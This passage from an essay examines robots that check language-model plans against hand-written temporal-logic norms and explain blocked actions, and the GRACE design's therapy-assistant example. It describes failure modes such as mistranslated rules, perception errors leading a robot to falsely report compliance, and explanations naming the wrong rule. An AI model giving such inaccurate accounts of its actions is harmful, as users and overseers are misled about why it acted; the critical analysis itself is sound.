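3. A person who can read temporal logic checks the formula.
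4. The program joins all the approved formulas with "and" and converts them into a finite state machine, as the shopping robot's planner does with its rules.
5. When someone asks for the pie, the language model that plans the robot's actions proposes picking it up. The state machine shows that this would break a rule, so the program blocks it.
6. Another prompt gives a language model the rules in English, the blocked action and the facts that would have changed, and asks for the reason. It might answer that the robot was about to pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge.
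7. The planner reads this message and tries again, this time putting the salmon away first.

The message in the sixth step goes to the planner, but the robot could tell the person much the same thing. Yang and colleagues consider language models too unreliable to decide whether an action is allowed, so they use them only to explain the decision. They report that the system strictly followed its rules in a simulated home and on real robots.

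That result only means that the robot obeyed the formulas, which may not match what the person meant. A kitchen can have both a fridge and a freezer, and the first step may pick the wrong one. The word "until" causes a subtler problem, because in standard temporal logic the formula is true only if the salmon ends up in the freezer at some point. The person only prohibited something, but the robot also has a duty to put the fish away, even if its only task is to dust the shelves. The human checker would have to notice this, but most people who give a robot household rules cannot read temporal logic.

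A robot's perception can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues assume that the system always knows which facts are true, and in the simulated home the simulator supplied those facts. A real robot that confused a parcel of vegetables with the salmon would pick up the pie too early and mistakenly report that it had followed the rule.

The explanation can be wrong too. The state machine combines all the rules, and in the paper's example the language model receives the whole list and has to work out which one the action broke, so it could name the wrong one. The robot would then give a false reason, even though the program had blocked the action for a good one. One of the paper's sample messages contains a small mistake, saying that "the user" is trying to enter the bathroom when it is the robot. A program that looked up the broken rule and inserted it into a fixed sentence would avoid this,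 but it would sound more like the robot with the mug.

### When the stored norms run out

Even if every step works, the robot can only cite the norms it has. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary therapy assistant. In the GRACE design, a logical module works out which kinds of action the norms permit, a second module, such as a language model, chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything the norms don't permit. GRACE builds on the system in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), which restricts a learning agent to actions that fit the moral reasons it recognises.

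The therapy assistant starts with two norms: to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the first norm applies and the assistant tells nobody. If someone asked why, it could truthfully answer that it was protecting private information. That answer would meet every condition in the argument for stored norms, even though the decision is terrible.

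A human adviser then adds a norm to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy. Next time, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new norm conflicts with the norm about the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two, so GRACE permits either action and leaves the choice to the language model. The logical module can supply the reason both were allowed, but the reason for picking one could come only from the language model, and would be as uncertain as any other reason a language model generates. The designers could instead require the assistant to call a person whenever two serious norms conflict and neither is ranked above the other.

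The main objection to stored norms is the work they require. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out that people have to translate each norm into logic by hand, and that systems built this way adapt poorly to changing situations. It proposes using language models to learn norms and reason about them instead. This seems right for most everyday norms, such as how to greet a visitor, because it matters little whether the robot gives its real reason. A care home could still write down its norms about medicine, privacy and residents' belongings. These are few enough for staff to check each one, and a resident who objected to what the robot did could ask to see the rule and argue for changing it.
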